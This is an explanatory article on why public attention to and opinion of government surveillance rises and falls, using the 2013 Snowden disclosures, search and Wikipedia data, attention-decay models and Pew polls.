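# Why Public Concern about Government Surveillance Rises and Falls

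## What does it mean for concern about surveillance to rise or fall?

Government surveillance is the monitoring of people's communications, movements or associations by state agencies, often through records that private companies hold. Agencies keep much of it secret, so the public usually learns of a programme from a disclosure, such as a leak or a newspaper investigation. Attention tends to jump then and fall within weeks, often while the monitoring continues. The best-known case began in June 2013, when newspapers started publishing classified documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA).

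In the first story, on June 5, the Guardian reported that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Verizon customers in bulk. *NSA Surveillance Leaks*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress that September, listed what the records contained: the number dialled from, the number dialled, and the date and length of the call. They did not include the conversation or the subscriber's name, though civil liberties advocates answered that a phone number is easy to tie to a person. The programme had been running for seven years. Its legal basis was Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI ask a special court to order the handover of "any tangible thing" relevant to an authorised investigation. Critics doubted that the calls of millions of people could all be relevant to such an investigation.

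A day later, The Washington Post and The Guardian reported on PRISM, through which the NSA obtained emails, chats, photographs and other content from large American internet companies. The Post wrote that the government was "tapping directly into" the central servers of nine of them. The companies denied giving the government direct access, and the Director of National Intelligence described PRISM as an internal computer system that helped analysts reach communications acquired under a different law, Section 702.

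Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American providers. Before 2007 the government needed a court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence can jointly approve, for up to a year, the targeting of foreigners whom they reasonably believe to be overseas. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the programme annually but does not rule on each target. According to a 2011 opinion of that court cited by the Congressional Research Service, the NSA was gathering 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702. The collection also picks up Americans' calls, texts and emails. As McDaniel explains in *A key U.S.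 spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026), federal law enforcement regularly searches the database for Americans' information without first showing a court probable cause. The statute lapsed in June 2026 (Techdirt, *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires Because Donald Trump Tried To Tie It*, 2026), but collection may continue until the court's current approval runs out.

### Attention, salience, opinion and behaviour

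People who say the public "has stopped caring" about government surveillance may mean any of four things. Researchers measure each one differently, and one can change without the others.

Attention is how much people look at, search for or talk about a subject in a given period. Search engines and websites record it daily, so their data can show a reaction lasting only a week or two, which a yearly poll would miss. Preibusch (2015), in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, took queries from American users of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and compared the share of users who searched for a term each week with the share in the three weeks before June 6, 2013. Shares are more reliable than raw counts because the total number of searches varies considerably. Daily volume for the word "Wikipedia" varied by up to 33 per cent in those three weeks, while its share hardly changed. Preibusch also tracked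 visits to Wikipedia's articles on privacy and surveillance. He measured press coverage separately, by counting new web pages that mentioned the subject, because coverage reflects what journalists publish rather than what readers look for. After June 2013, searches fell back while coverage continued.

Search counts can be misleading. Searches for "government" rose steeply that October, probably because the federal government shut down. Someone who wants background on surveillance may look it up only once, whereas someone following Snowden's whereabouts has to search repeatedly. A drop in searches can therefore mean that people have found out what they wanted to know.

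Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it weighs against other issues. Pollsters usually measure it with an open question. Gallup, for example, asks Americans to name the "most important problem" without giving them a list to choose from. Because each person names one problem, or at most a few, surveillance can drop out of the results because prices have risen, even if no respondent has changed their mind about surveillance.

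Opinion is whether people approve or disapprove of a practice when asked, however little they otherwise think about it. Opinion of a leak is different from opinion of the programme it exposed. In a 2014 survey, Pew Research Center found that Americans were almost equally divided over whether Snowden's leaks had served or harmed the public interest, and that a majority wanted the government to prosecute him. Neither finding shows what they thought of the phone-records programme, since a person can want the programme ended and still want the leaker prosecuted. Pollsters also ask how worried people are about a practice. That worry is concern in the strict sense, and it can exist alongside approval, as when someone accepts a programme as necessary but fears its misuse.

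Behaviour is what people do, including what they stop doing. One sign of concern is the use of privacy tools such as Tor, a network that hides a user's location and browsing by routing traffic through several relays. Preibusch estimated the number of Tor users from their software's routine requests for an updated list of relays. He also counted how many users of Microsoft's Internet Explorer opened the browser's privacy settings, whether or not they changed any. These figures can overstate or understate concern. Tor's user numbers quadrupled in September 2013 because cybercriminals were misusing the network. People who install nothing may still be worried. In NPR's *Most Americans Behavior Unchanged After Snowden Revelations Study Finds*, Pew's Mary Madden reported that some did not want to look suspicious, while others felt they lacked the expertise or the time.

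Polls on pollution in the 1970s show how far these measures can diverge. In 1965 Gallup gave Americans a list of ten national problems and asked which three the government should attend to most; 17 per cent chose air and water pollution. In late April 1970, just after the first Earth Day, 53 per cent did. Then pollution almost disappeared from answers to open questions about the country's biggest problems, as inflation, unemployment and the energy crisis took its place. Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern*, a review of the decade's polls, compares that fall with answers to direct questions about pollution. The share who called air pollution "very serious" rose from 34 per cent in 1973 to 66 per cent in the autumn of 1976. In 1977, 68 per cent said they would rather pay higher prices and taxes than put up with more pollution, up from 60 per cent two years earlier. So salience fell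 sharply while concern nearly doubled and opinion, if anything, hardened.

The same caution applies to surveillance. When commentators report that the public has lost interest, they usually rely on a fall in attention or salience, and neither shows whether people have come to accept the monitoring.

### Visible devices, visible programmes, visible consequences

Unlike dirty air, surveillance is often imperceptible to the people under it, which matters for all four measures. Surveillance can have three kinds of perceptible features, and a practice may have one without the others.

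A number-plate reader, a roadside camera that records passing vehicles' plates, is a device any driver can see. The driver cannot see how long the police keep the records, which other agencies may search them, or whether the software can reconstruct a month of journeys. Those facts make up the programme, which becomes visible only when somebody publishes them. The consequences become visible when identifiable people turn out to have been stopped, questioned or followed because of what the system recorded.

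The NSA's phone-records programme used no device that people could notice, and it was secret until Snowden disclosed it in June 2013. Even then, its consequences for individuals remained almost as obscure as before. A Verizon customer now knew that the agency probably held a record of her calls, but she had no ordinary way to learn whether an analyst had ever looked at it. Once the story left the front pages, nothing in her day would remind her of the programme. Other kinds of surveillance can have everyday reminders, such as a camera at the end of the street or a neighbour whom the police have wrongly pulled over.

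### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The standard account of why public interest comes and goes is *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay on the environmental movement by the economist Anthony Downs. Downs argued that the public's sense of crisis follows changes in real conditions less than it follows a regular cycle of rising interest and then boredom. The cycle has five stages, which vary in length but almost always come in the same order.

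In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and experts or interest groups may already be alarmed, but the wider public takes little notice. The condition itself is usually worse at this stage than when the public starts paying attention. A dramatic series of events then leads to what Downs called "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". People become alarmed but also believe that society can solve the problem fairly quickly, and politicians feel strong pressure to say so.

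In the third stage, people slowly realise what a solution would require. It would take a lot of money and sacrifices from large groups, because part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit somebody, often millions of people. Downs's example was the car, which causes smog and congestion but which its owners don't want to give up. This realisation gradually leads into the fourth stage, in which intense interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and push it out of their minds, and some get bored; most feel a mixture. By then another issue is usually entering its own second stage and has the advantage of being new.

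In the last stage, post-problem, public attention stays lower for a long time, with occasional revivals. But agencies, programmes and laws created during the period of enthusiasm tend to survive it, and Downs thought that a problem that had been through the cycle would almost always get more attention and effort than one the public had yet to discover.

The Snowden story fits the first two stages of this scheme fairly well. Seven years of bulk collection are a plausible pre-problem stage, and June 2013 was certainly an alarmed discovery. Whether the later stages follow depends on the kind of problem surveillance is, because Downs held that not every major problem goes through the cycle. Those that do generally meet three conditions to some degree.

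The first condition is that most people suffer from the problem much less than some minority does. Downs had in mind poverty or unemployment, which usually afflicted under 15 per cent of the population, so most people had no suffering of their own to keep their attention on the problem. Surveillance meets this condition if what matters is the harm people feel. Bulk collection took in the records of millions of ordinary customers, but people can be monitored without suffering from it. *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy* (Westin, 2003) describes a 1978 survey in which 78 per cent of Americans said they had never been the victim of what they felt was an improper invasion of privacy. Some may have been victims without knowing it, but an invasion they didn't know about could not remind them of the problem. Surveillance may even be a more extreme case than poverty, because poor people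 know that they are poor and can press their case between periods of public interest, whereas someone harmed by a secret programme may never find out.

Downs's second condition was that the suffering should come from arrangements that bring significant benefits to a majority or to a powerful minority. Section 702 fits this well. McDaniel notes the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, and its defenders present the benefit as safety for everyone. The phone-records programme fits less well. The Obama administration argued that both programmes had helped to disrupt terrorist plots, but the Congressional Research Service found that some critics accepted the value of Section 702 while doubting that of the phone-records programme. The bills then before Congress dealt mainly with the phone records, as the condition would suggest,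 since reform sacrifices least where the benefit is most in doubt. This is not strong evidence for Downs, however, because the phone programme was also the one aimed at domestic records, and that alone could explain why Congress started there.

The third condition is that the problem is not intrinsically exciting, or no longer is. Simonpoli (2023), in a student guide to the essay, quotes Downs's reason, which is that much of the public consumes news "as a form of entertainment". Downs pointed to the urban riots of the 1960s, which kept the public interested in their causes for as long as they were on television every night. A database of call records provides no such footage. The drama in 2013 came from Snowden's flight, and Preibusch's data support this, since searches for Snowden's name stayed high through weeks when searches for "privacy" barely changed. Surveillance meets the condition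 most of the time, except when a person or an incident gives the public a story to follow.

### Where the model is weak

A good fit with three loosely worded conditions is only weak evidence for Downs's model. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, observed that Downs had based the model on a perception of the ecology issue, without quantitative analysis. They also noted that his essay is ambiguous about the model's scope, applying the cycle to "most key domestic problems" in one place and saying in another that "not all major social problems" go through it. It is unclear, too, whether the public recognises the costs before or after the government acts. The order matters because a law or agency that public enthusiasm has already produced will not disappear on its own when the enthusiasm cools.

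Peters and Hogwood tried to supply the missing measurements. They coded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, sorted them by policy area, and looked for peaks. Almost every area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks tended to fall during or just after the height of public concern. In the five areas where they could compare both sides of the peak, activity was on average 66 per cent greater afterwards than before, much as Downs had supposed. Some of that difference may arise because their first "decade" covers only seven years and their last more than twelve. Some of the peaks are also low. Natural resources had 29 per cent of its activity in the 1970s and 26 per cent in the 1930s, where an even spread over the five periods would give 20. The study also counts changes to government bodies by decade, so it reveals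 little about bursts of public interest that last only a month.

Downs gave no durations, which makes his model hard to refute. It fits a subject that fades in three weeks as well as one that fades in ten years. His essay also dealt only with domestic issues, as Petersen (2010) points out in *Revisiting Downs' Issue-Attention Cycle* before extending the model, with some modification, to international terrorism. Section 702 doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is a foreign-intelligence power whose critics object mostly to its domestic effects.

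Ecology itself is a difficult case for Downs's model. Salience dropped after 1970, as the cycle requires, but the polls on air and water pollution show that worry increased, and Dunlap and Scarce (1991), in *Environmental problems and protection*, found that public support for environmental protection had lasted and had recently risen substantially. The model is consistent with this evidence if it concerns only attention and salience, but then it does not address whether people still object to a practice after they have stopped thinking about it.

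Worry about privacy has not always risen and fallen in short cycles either. The 1978 survey that Westin reports found 64 per cent of Americans concerned about threats to their personal privacy, up from 34 per cent in 1970. The years between saw FBI and CIA abuses and Watergate, the scandal over illegal spying and its cover-up that ended Richard Nixon's presidency. Westin judges that privacy moved from a third-level social issue to a second-level one. Attention may have risen and fallen between the two surveys, but worry was still well above its 1970 level in 1978.

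## How long did attention to the Snowden disclosures last?

Most of the extra attention disappeared within about five weeks, but it lasted far longer for some subjects. Interest in privacy as a general topic hardly rose, while interest in surveillance rose sharply and was back to normal by early July 2013. People kept looking up Snowden and the NSA for months, and in spring 2014 Google searches for the agency were still at about twice their earlier level.

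Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* provides the most detailed record. Preibusch compared the six weeks from June 6, 2013 with the three-week baseline to measure the immediate reaction, then followed the same measures for 30 weeks, into the first days of January 2014. The 30-week figures are harder to interpret because the seasons and other news also affect web use. The search data and the counts of privacy-tool users cover the United States. The figures on general browsing and browser settings come from worldwide samples of people who had agreed to share their data, and who may care less about privacy than most.

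### Searches and page visits

On June 6 the number of Bing users searching for "NSA", "surveillance" or "government" rose by between 20 and 80 in every 100,000, depending on the word. Searches for "PRISM" rose by 10 in every 100,000 during the first week and then returned to their original level. Searches for "privacy" rose by 3 in every 100,000 at most. Only "NSA" and "Snowden" stayed above the baseline for all six weeks, and searches for "NSA" were declining steadily. By the eleventh week no term was more than 20 in 100,000 above its starting level.

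Preibusch had picked these words by hand, so his list might have missed people who expressed the same interest differently. As a check, he also combined all the privacy-related terms that an automatic method found from how users reworded their searches. The combined measure showed no significant change, either immediately or over the longer period.

Page visits rose much more in proportion, partly because few people had been reading about these subjects before.

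| Pages | Early increase over baseline | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages about Snowden | About a hundredfold | Still well above baseline in the longer period |
| Web pages about surveillance | 250% | Fell steadily; no clear difference from baseline in week five |
| Web pages about PRISM | 95% | All six weeks, but not beyond |
| Web pages about privacy | 4% (not significant) | First week, then up to 13% below baseline |
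| Wikipedia article on surveillance | 75% | Back to baseline by week five |
| Wikipedia article on privacy | 23% | Back to baseline by week two |

The figures for surveillance agree well, given that one comes from a worldwide sample of browsing and the other from Wikipedia. Both had returned to normal by the fifth week, which began on July 4.

Some of the fall could come from people who looked surveillance up once and had no need to return. Preibusch tested this on Wikipedia. If it were right, the article on Snowden should have kept more of its readers than the articles on privacy and surveillance. Instead, its weekly readership fell by 80 per cent between the first reaction and the longer period, against 13 per cent for the other two. The test is weaker than these figures suggest. Wikipedia's editors created the Snowden article on June 9, at the height of the story, so the news brought nearly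 all its early readers. The news increased the privacy article's regular readership by only 23 per cent, so that article could not have lost 80 per cent of its readers by returning to normal.

Visits to Microsoft's privacy statement did not follow the general pattern. They rose by up to 12 per cent in the first six weeks and stayed above the baseline for all 30 weeks. Early reports had named Microsoft as one of the companies supplying data to PRISM, so some customers may have wanted to know what the company shared. But there was no significant increase in the first week, when the news was freshest, and Preibusch had no comparable figures from 2012 to rule out a seasonal rise.

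### Privacy tools

Installing software to hide from surveillance takes more effort than looking something up, so it is better evidence of worry, and this response was even smaller. The number of Americans using the Tor network rose by at most 10 per cent, or 15,000 users, and only in the third, fourth and fifth weeks. The rise was this small even though The Washington Post had put Tor first in a list of five ways for readers to stop the NSA from spying on them.

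A graph of Tor's users over the whole year gives a very different impression, because it includes the fourfold jump that cybercriminals caused in September. *Analyzing Trends in Tor* (2022) notes that many news outlets attributed the increase to Snowden. It also describes Mevade, the network of hijacked computers behind the jump, which received its orders through Tor. The jump was also far too large and too late to fit the reaction in June and July.

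Anonymox, a Firefox add-on that hides a user's internet address, more than doubled its American users during 2013, to over 200,000. But it had been growing before the disclosures began in June, and once Preibusch allowed for that trend, they had no detectable effect. The share of Internet Explorer users who opened the privacy settings in a given month rose by up to 2.8 percentage points. Because the sample was small, Preibusch treated this rise as only approaching statistical significance, and found no significant rise later.

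Searches for such tools also barely increased. In the first week, the share of users searching for Tor rose by about 2 in every 100,000, and the share searching for encryption in general rose by about 1 in every 100,000. Few people had even looked for the software, so the difficulty of using it probably doesn't fully explain why it gained so few new users.

### The royal baby

Preibusch gauged the size of the reaction by comparing it with three other news events of that summer: the election of Hassan Rouhani as president of Iran, the US Open golf tournament, and the birth of Prince George. On the day after the birth, more than 2 per cent of Bing users searched for the baby. Daily searches for "NSA" and "Snowden" each peaked at 0.4 per cent of users. Even if no one searched for both terms, their combined peak would be less than half the figure for the baby. Golf searches rose by 250 users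 in every 100,000 during the tournament. Rouhani's election raised searches for his name by only about 4 in 100,000, a smaller rise than PRISM's.

The comparison is better evidence of how high attention peaked than of how long it lasted, although it is usually cited as proof of the public's short attention span. Searches for golf fell below their normal level as soon as the tournament ended, and interest in Rouhani was no longer significantly elevated in the second week, but searches for Snowden and the NSA remained elevated for at least six weeks. Compared with other news, the disclosures drew modest attention for a fairly long time.

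Searches for "privacy" also had larger peaks later in the year. In the nineteenth and twenty-eighth weeks, they were 30 and 50 in 100,000 above the baseline, at least ten times the increase that followed the disclosures. Those weeks coincided with reports that Facebook had removed a privacy setting and that Google had removed privacy features from Gmail and Android. News about government surveillance was also continuing, so the cause is uncertain. But a changed setting, unlike most news of a secret programme, gives people something to look up and do about their own accounts.

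All these figures use searches on one search engine, Bing, as a proxy for interest. Preibusch cites evidence that Bing may appeal more than its rivals to people who care about privacy, in which case the true increases were even smaller. The figures could also understate the increases, because they exclude anyone who left Bing for a more private search engine. DuckDuckGo, which advertises its privacy practices, attributed a rise in its daily queries to PRISM, though it did not publish its number of users. Searches also miss people who followed the story on television or discussed it in person. Some people may even have avoided the subject online for fear of being watched, a possibility that Jonathon Penney later investigated using Wikipedia's readership figures.

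### Did the press lose interest first?

A drop in coverage does not readily explain the fall in searches. In Preibusch's count of new web pages mentioning "Snowden", "PRISM" or "surveillance", coverage dipped in the second week and then grew. On July 2 more than 1 per cent of all newly found documents mentioned Snowden, and over the following days an average of more than 240,000 new documents a day mentioned PRISM. More documents on surveillance appeared in week six than in week one, although by then visits to pages on the subject were back to normal. Coverage showed no noticeable downward trend over the full 30 weeks.

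So a lack of material cannot explain why interest fell. However, Preibusch's count is a crude measure of what people were likely to see, because it gives a front-page story the same weight as a blog post that repeats it. A system failure also left gaps in the count in October and late December. The finding that documents about Snowden were 18 times as common in week 30 as on June 6 means little, because his name was not yet public on June 6.

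Prominent newspaper coverage declined while the total volume of online writing held up. Russell and Waisbord (2017), in *The Snowden Revelations and the Networked Fourth Estate*, counted stories mentioning the NSA or Snowden in several American outlets. The New York Times ran 119 in June 2013, 56 in July, 34 in August, 27 in September and 52 in October. It ran more than 40 a month in November and December, then fewer in 2014. The Wall Street Journal's coverage followed a similar pattern.

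The decline in news coverage could account for part of the fall in searches. *What We Read, What We Search* (2018) cites research on the Ebola outbreak which found that news coverage was a significant driver of web searches in the United States, in the sense that changes in coverage helped to predict later changes in searching. With Snowden the influence may have run in both directions, since editors can also see what readers have stopped clicking on. But the timing suggests that readers lost interest first. In July The New York Times was still printing nearly two stories a day, about half of June's total, while the extra visits to pages on surveillance had disappeared.

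### Google searches and Angela Merkel's phone

Google's records cover a longer period than Preibusch's and a more popular search engine. Google Trends sets the busiest point in a chosen period at 100 and reports all other search interest in proportion to it, without publishing totals. Graves reports in *America Is Bored of the NSA Story* that, on this scale, interest in Snowden had fallen to less than a quarter of its June peak by August, and interest in the NSA followed roughly the same pattern.

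There was another spike in late October, when news broke that the NSA had spied on German chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. Bing users also searched more for Snowden and the NSA in the autumn, by up to 60 in every 100,000. The burst of American coverage that Russell and Waisbord date from October 24 to November 13 also included a House Intelligence Committee hearing and a Washington Post report that the NSA had broken into Google's and Yahoo's data centres. The monthly counts and the search index cannot separate the effects of these stories.

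Wittes reported in *Mining Big Data for Public Opinion on NSA* that the search index for the NSA stood at 19 by spring 2014, roughly double its level before the leaks. That implies an earlier level of about 10, so the disclosures had added about 90 points at the peak. About a tenth of that increase remained after ten months. Whether attention lasted therefore depends on whether the 2014 level is compared with the peak or with the level before the leaks.

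Wittes found much more search interest in Washington than in any other city. Nextgov's *Everything We Learned From Edward Snowden in 2013* (2013) observed that Snowden had repeatedly dominated policy discussion in the capital that year but had not made Google's list of top searches. Much of the remaining attention may have come from a specialised audience. When President Obama announced his reforms in January 2014, a poll by Pew Research Center and USA Today, which Graves reports, found that half of Americans had heard nothing about them and another 41 per cent had heard only a little.

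### Fast and slow forgetting

Studies of collective memory, which use citations, page views and similar counts to measure how quickly societies forget, often find a steep drop in attention followed by a long, shallow decline. One model explains this pattern by supposing that attention has two sources. People talk about something new, but the talk soon fades. Some of it leaves records, such as articles and books, which people keep consulting afterward.

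Write *u* for the attention that comes from conversation and *v* for the attention that comes from records. Conversation fades at a rate *p* and turns into records at a rate *r*, while records lose their hold at a slower rate *q*. The changes over time *t* are then

du/dt = −(p + r)u

dv/dt = ru − qv

At the start all the attention comes from conversation, and its amount is *N*. Solving the two equations and adding the results gives total attention, *S(t)*:

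**S(t) = N/(p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p + r)t) + re^(−qt)]**

Here *e* is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The first term in the square brackets shrinks quickly and the second slowly.

Suppose that time is in weeks and that p = 0.75, r = 0.05 and q = 0.02. These rates are invented for illustration; nobody has estimated them from the Snowden data. The formula becomes

S(t)/N = 0.936e^(−0.8t) + 0.064e^(−0.02t)

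After one week, 48 per cent of the original attention remains, falling to about 10 per cent after four weeks and 3.5 per cent after thirty. Records overtake conversation as the main source of attention after about three and a half weeks. If conversation left no records (*r* = 0), about 5 per cent would remain after four weeks and practically nothing after thirty. Nearly all the lasting attention therefore depends on *r*, even though *r* is much smaller than *p*.

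The example also shows why a return to baseline does not prove that interest has disappeared. Readership of Wikipedia's article on surveillance rose by 75 per cent at first. If 3.5 per cent of that increase had remained in week thirty, the article would have had under 3 per cent more readers than normal, a difference that ordinary variation would easily hide. A lasting effect is much easier to detect for a name such as Snowden's, which almost nobody had looked up before.

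The model's original data were on scientific papers, patents, songs, films and athletes' biographies, and its time unit was the year. Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, argue that a yearly model of this kind would not suit day-to-day attention. They collected daily views of English Wikipedia articles for 300 days after earthquakes, air accidents, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of well-known people. Their formula keeps the fast exponential decline but replaces the slow one with a power law, a curve that flattens more and more as time passes:

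S(t) = C₁e^(−βt) + C₂t^(−α)

*C₁* and *C₂* set the sizes of the two parts. The typical value of *β* was about 0.4 a day, which halves the fast part about every two days. The typical *α* was about 0.3, which halves the slow part between day 11 and day 110. The slow part became larger than the fast part 10 or 11 days after the peak, with little variation between kinds of event. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) reports a similar pattern in mentions of public figures who had died, with the slow part becoming larger after 14 days in the news and 18 on Twitter.

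The agreement on a scale of weeks matters more than the exact day. Igarashi and colleagues found that rival formulas fitted nearly as well, and one fitted slightly better for deaths and mass murders, so the switching point partly reflects the choice of equation. They also interpret the two parts as two groups of readers, one with a passing interest and one with a lasting interest, but they had only total page views, not data on individuals. Most importantly, an earthquake happens once, whereas the Snowden documents produced new stories for months, each of which could start its own decline in attention.

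### Are bursts of attention getting shorter?

The disclosures came as public discussion was speeding up. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, studied the 50 most used Twitter hashtags in every hour from 2013 to 2016, in a collection of about 43 billion tweets. The average time a hashtag spent in the top 50 fell from 17.5 hours in 2013 to 11.9 hours in 2016. Peaks in popularity were no lower, but topics rose and fell faster, and more topics became popular. Google searches, Reddit discussions, cinema ticket sales and phrases in books showed similar trends over different periods.

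The speed at which attention rose and faded hardly changed for Wikipedia articles and scientific papers. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues suggest that popularity matters less where people come for knowledge. If so, an equally important disclosure a few years later might have faded sooner on social media but not on Wikipedia. The trend toward shorter attention cannot explain why interest in Snowden faded in 2013, because that was the first year of the Twitter data and so the year when attention faded most slowly.

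Their explanation for the trend is more useful here. In their model, the amount of content about topic *i*, written *Lᵢ*, changes as follows:

dLᵢ/dt = r_p Lᵢ × [1 − (r_c/K)∫e^(−α(t−t′))Lᵢ(t′)dt′ − cΣLⱼ]

People imitate what is already popular and so produce new content at a rate *r_p*. Boredom and competition from other topics slow the growth. The integral adds up everything published on the topic so far, which people consume at a rate *r_c* and gradually forget at a rate *α* (a different quantity from the *α* of Igarashi and colleagues). The more they remember, the more the topic bores them. *K* sets how much they can absorb. The last term is competition from all other topics, *Lⱼ*, with strength *c*. Raising the rates of production and consumption together was enough to reproduce the shorter peaks. In this model, people can lose interest in a topic because too much is published about it,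 which would fit the summer of 2013, when interest in surveillance fell as the number of documents grew.

### Releasing the documents in stages

Snowden worried from the start that people would see the documents and shrug. In *snoop snoop song*, a 2013 Harper's interview, Glenn Greenwald, who broke the first story in the Guardian, recalled this as Snowden's one fear. Both men wanted to hold the public's attention long enough for a real debate. According to Greenwald, as reported by SecurityWeek, Snowden wanted the journalists to publish the documents one by one. Greenwald later compared the process to a fireworks display in which the best comes last. The Awl's *What Would Glenn Greenwald Do?* judged the strategy sound because it kept the story at "a long, rolling boil".

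Marc Ambinder took the opposite view in The Week's *Does the public still care about the NSA?*, suggesting that the "drip-drop" of revelations had stopped being revelatory. By then the press had published 1,057 pages out of a reported 1.7 million. His evidence for waning interest included a poll in which the largest group had no opinion on whether Snowden had done the right thing. That is weak evidence, because people can follow a story closely and still be undecided about the leaker.

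The decay model shows how staging the releases could work. If a second story arrived in week 20, when the news about Merkel's phone broke, and drew half as much attention as the first, total attention in week 24 would be about 9 per cent of the original peak, compared with 4 per cent without the second story. This uses the same invented rates and assumes that earlier stories do not make the public less receptive to later ones. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues assume that they do, until people have had time to forget. On their account spacing is decisive, because people would be less receptive to a new document published within days of the last, but might be receptive again after a gap of months.

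There is some evidence for both sides. Searches rose again in October after a quiet August and September, which would have been unlikely if the journalists had published everything in June. But this rise was smaller than the first peak. In the later months, Preibusch found spikes in searches for "Snowden" and "NSA" but no notable increase for "surveillance" or "PRISM". How much it helped to spread out the stories is unknown, because there is no comparable case in which the same material was released all at once.

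In Britain, later events revived the subject without new documents from Snowden's archive. Wahl-Jorgensen, Bennett and Taylor (2017), in *The Normalization of Surveillance and the Invisibility of Digital Citizenship*, identified the peaks in British coverage of Snowden and related surveillance issues. The 2013 peaks followed new documents or the treatment of the people publishing them, such as the detention of Greenwald's partner at Heathrow. The last two peaks came in November 2014, after a parliamentary report on the murder of a soldier, Lee Rigby, and in January 2015, after the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. Both events prompted debate about how far technology companies should help the state find terrorists.

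## Did the disclosures change what people thought and did?

Americans turned against the NSA's data collection, but only after most of the extra public attention had faded. In July 2013, when searches about surveillance were already back to normal, slightly more people approved of the programme than disapproved. By January 2014, a majority disapproved. The evidence on behaviour is weaker. About three in ten adults later told pollsters they had done something to hide their information from the government. Wikipedia articles related to terrorism also drew fewer readers, although fear of being watched may explain only part of the drop.

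### Approval of the programme

Pew asked three times whether people approved or disapproved of the government collecting telephone and internet data "as part of anti-terrorism efforts".

| Dates of interviews | Adults interviewed | Approve | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12–16, 2013 | 1,512 | 48% | 47% |
| July 17–21, 2013 | 1,480 | 50% | 44% |
| January 15–19, 2014 | 1,504 | 40% | 53% |

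The first two results come from Pew Research Center's *Public Split over Impact of NSA Leak, But Most Want Snowden Prosecuted* (2013) and *Few See Adequate Limits on NSA Surveillance Program*, and the third from Pew's *Obama's NSA Speech Has Little Impact on Skeptical Public* (2014). With samples of this size, two polls can differ by about four points by chance, so the small rise in July could be chance. The ten-point fall that followed is too large to dismiss as chance. Pew did not repeat the question between July and January, so these polls cannot show whether a particular story, such as the one about Angela Merkel's phone, caused the fall.

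Between June and January, approval of the programme fell from 58 to 46 per cent among Democrats and from 45 to 37 per cent among Republicans. It fell furthest among Black Americans (from 60 to 43 per cent) and Hispanic Americans (from 60 to 40 per cent). President Obama's declining popularity probably explains a small part of the change. Some people may have judged the programme by the president who defended it, but his approval rating fell by only three points between the July and January polls.

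Obama's reform speech on January 17 doesn't explain the fall in approval either, because approval had already fallen by then. Pew found the same level of approval in interviews on two nights before the speech and three nights after it, though three days is a short time for a speech to change opinion. Most people had heard little or nothing about his proposals, and 73 per cent of those who had heard anything thought the changes would make little difference to privacy.

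### How much depends on the question

In June 2013 other polls contradicted one another. iMediaEthics' *Why 3 Polls on NSA Snooping Produce Wildly Contradictory Results* compares a Pew and Washington Post poll, in which supporters of the NSA's surveillance led by 15 points, with a Gallup poll in which opponents led by 16 and a CBS poll in which they led by 20. The Pew and Post interviewers, who began the day after the first story, asked whether it was acceptable for the NSA to get "secret court orders" to track the calls of millions of Americans to investigate terrorism. Pew Research Center's *Public Says Investigate Terrorism, Even If It Intrudes on Privacy* (2013) reports that 56 per cent called this acceptable and 41 per cent did not.

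Support for surveillance depends heavily on how it is described. Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013) describes a July 2013 experiment in which interviewers gave 2,002 adults different descriptions of a data-collection programme. Support was 12 percentage points higher when the description included court approval and 9 points higher when it included anti-terrorism efforts. Support was also higher for collecting dates and phone numbers than for collecting what callers said. It ranged from 16 per cent for the least favourable description to 41 per cent for the most favourable.

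Even the highest approval in the experiment was below the 50 per cent that Pew found in its regular poll the same month. Pew attributed the difference to the experiment asking whether people *would* favour such a programme, while the regular poll asked about one that already existed. The wording could therefore shift the results by more than the disclosures did in half a year, so only the repeated question reliably shows change. Pew Research Center's *Public Perceptions of Privacy and Security in the Post-Snowden Era* describes a shift from "relatively clear support" to relative disapproval. That fits the 56 per cent in the first poll, but answers to the question Pew later repeated were almost evenly split at the start.

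In *Edward Snowden's impact*, the law professor Orin Kerr argued that the disclosures had affected opinion in some ways but hadn't caused a major shift. He thought Americans had long been about evenly divided over government surveillance and still were. Some of Pew's figures support him. In both July 2002 and June 2013, 45 per cent said the government should be able to monitor everyone's email and online activity if officials said this might prevent attacks. The share who said Americans shouldn't have to give up privacy and freedom to be safe from terrorism rose only from 68 per cent in early 2011 to 70 per cent in January 2014.

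Opinion on the actual programme, however, moved from a net six points in favour to a net thirteen against. In July 2013 Pew also found, for the first time since it began asking in 2004, that more people worried that anti-terrorism policies restricted civil liberties than that they did too little to protect the country. The share worried about civil liberties had risen by 15 points since October 2010, though some of that rise may have come before Snowden's disclosures. Kerr seems right about general principles, which hardly changed, but he understates the change in opinion on this programme unless "roughly evenly divided" can describe 40% in favour and 53% against.

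### Knowledge and disapproval

In *When It Comes To Public Opinion, More News Is Not Good News*, an NPR report from November 2013, Johnson instead concluded from the polls that the more Americans learned about surveillance, the less they supported it. In one of these polls, by Amy Zegart of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, people who could explain the NSA's collection of phone records, or could name the Director of National Intelligence, supported the intelligence agencies less than people who could not.

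This correlation does not establish that learning about the programme turned people against it. People who already disliked government surveillance had more reason to read about it, so their disapproval may have come first. Pew found a pattern consistent with this within days of the first story, when 31 per cent of those who considered the phone tracking unacceptable were following the news very closely, compared with 21 per cent of those who considered it acceptable.

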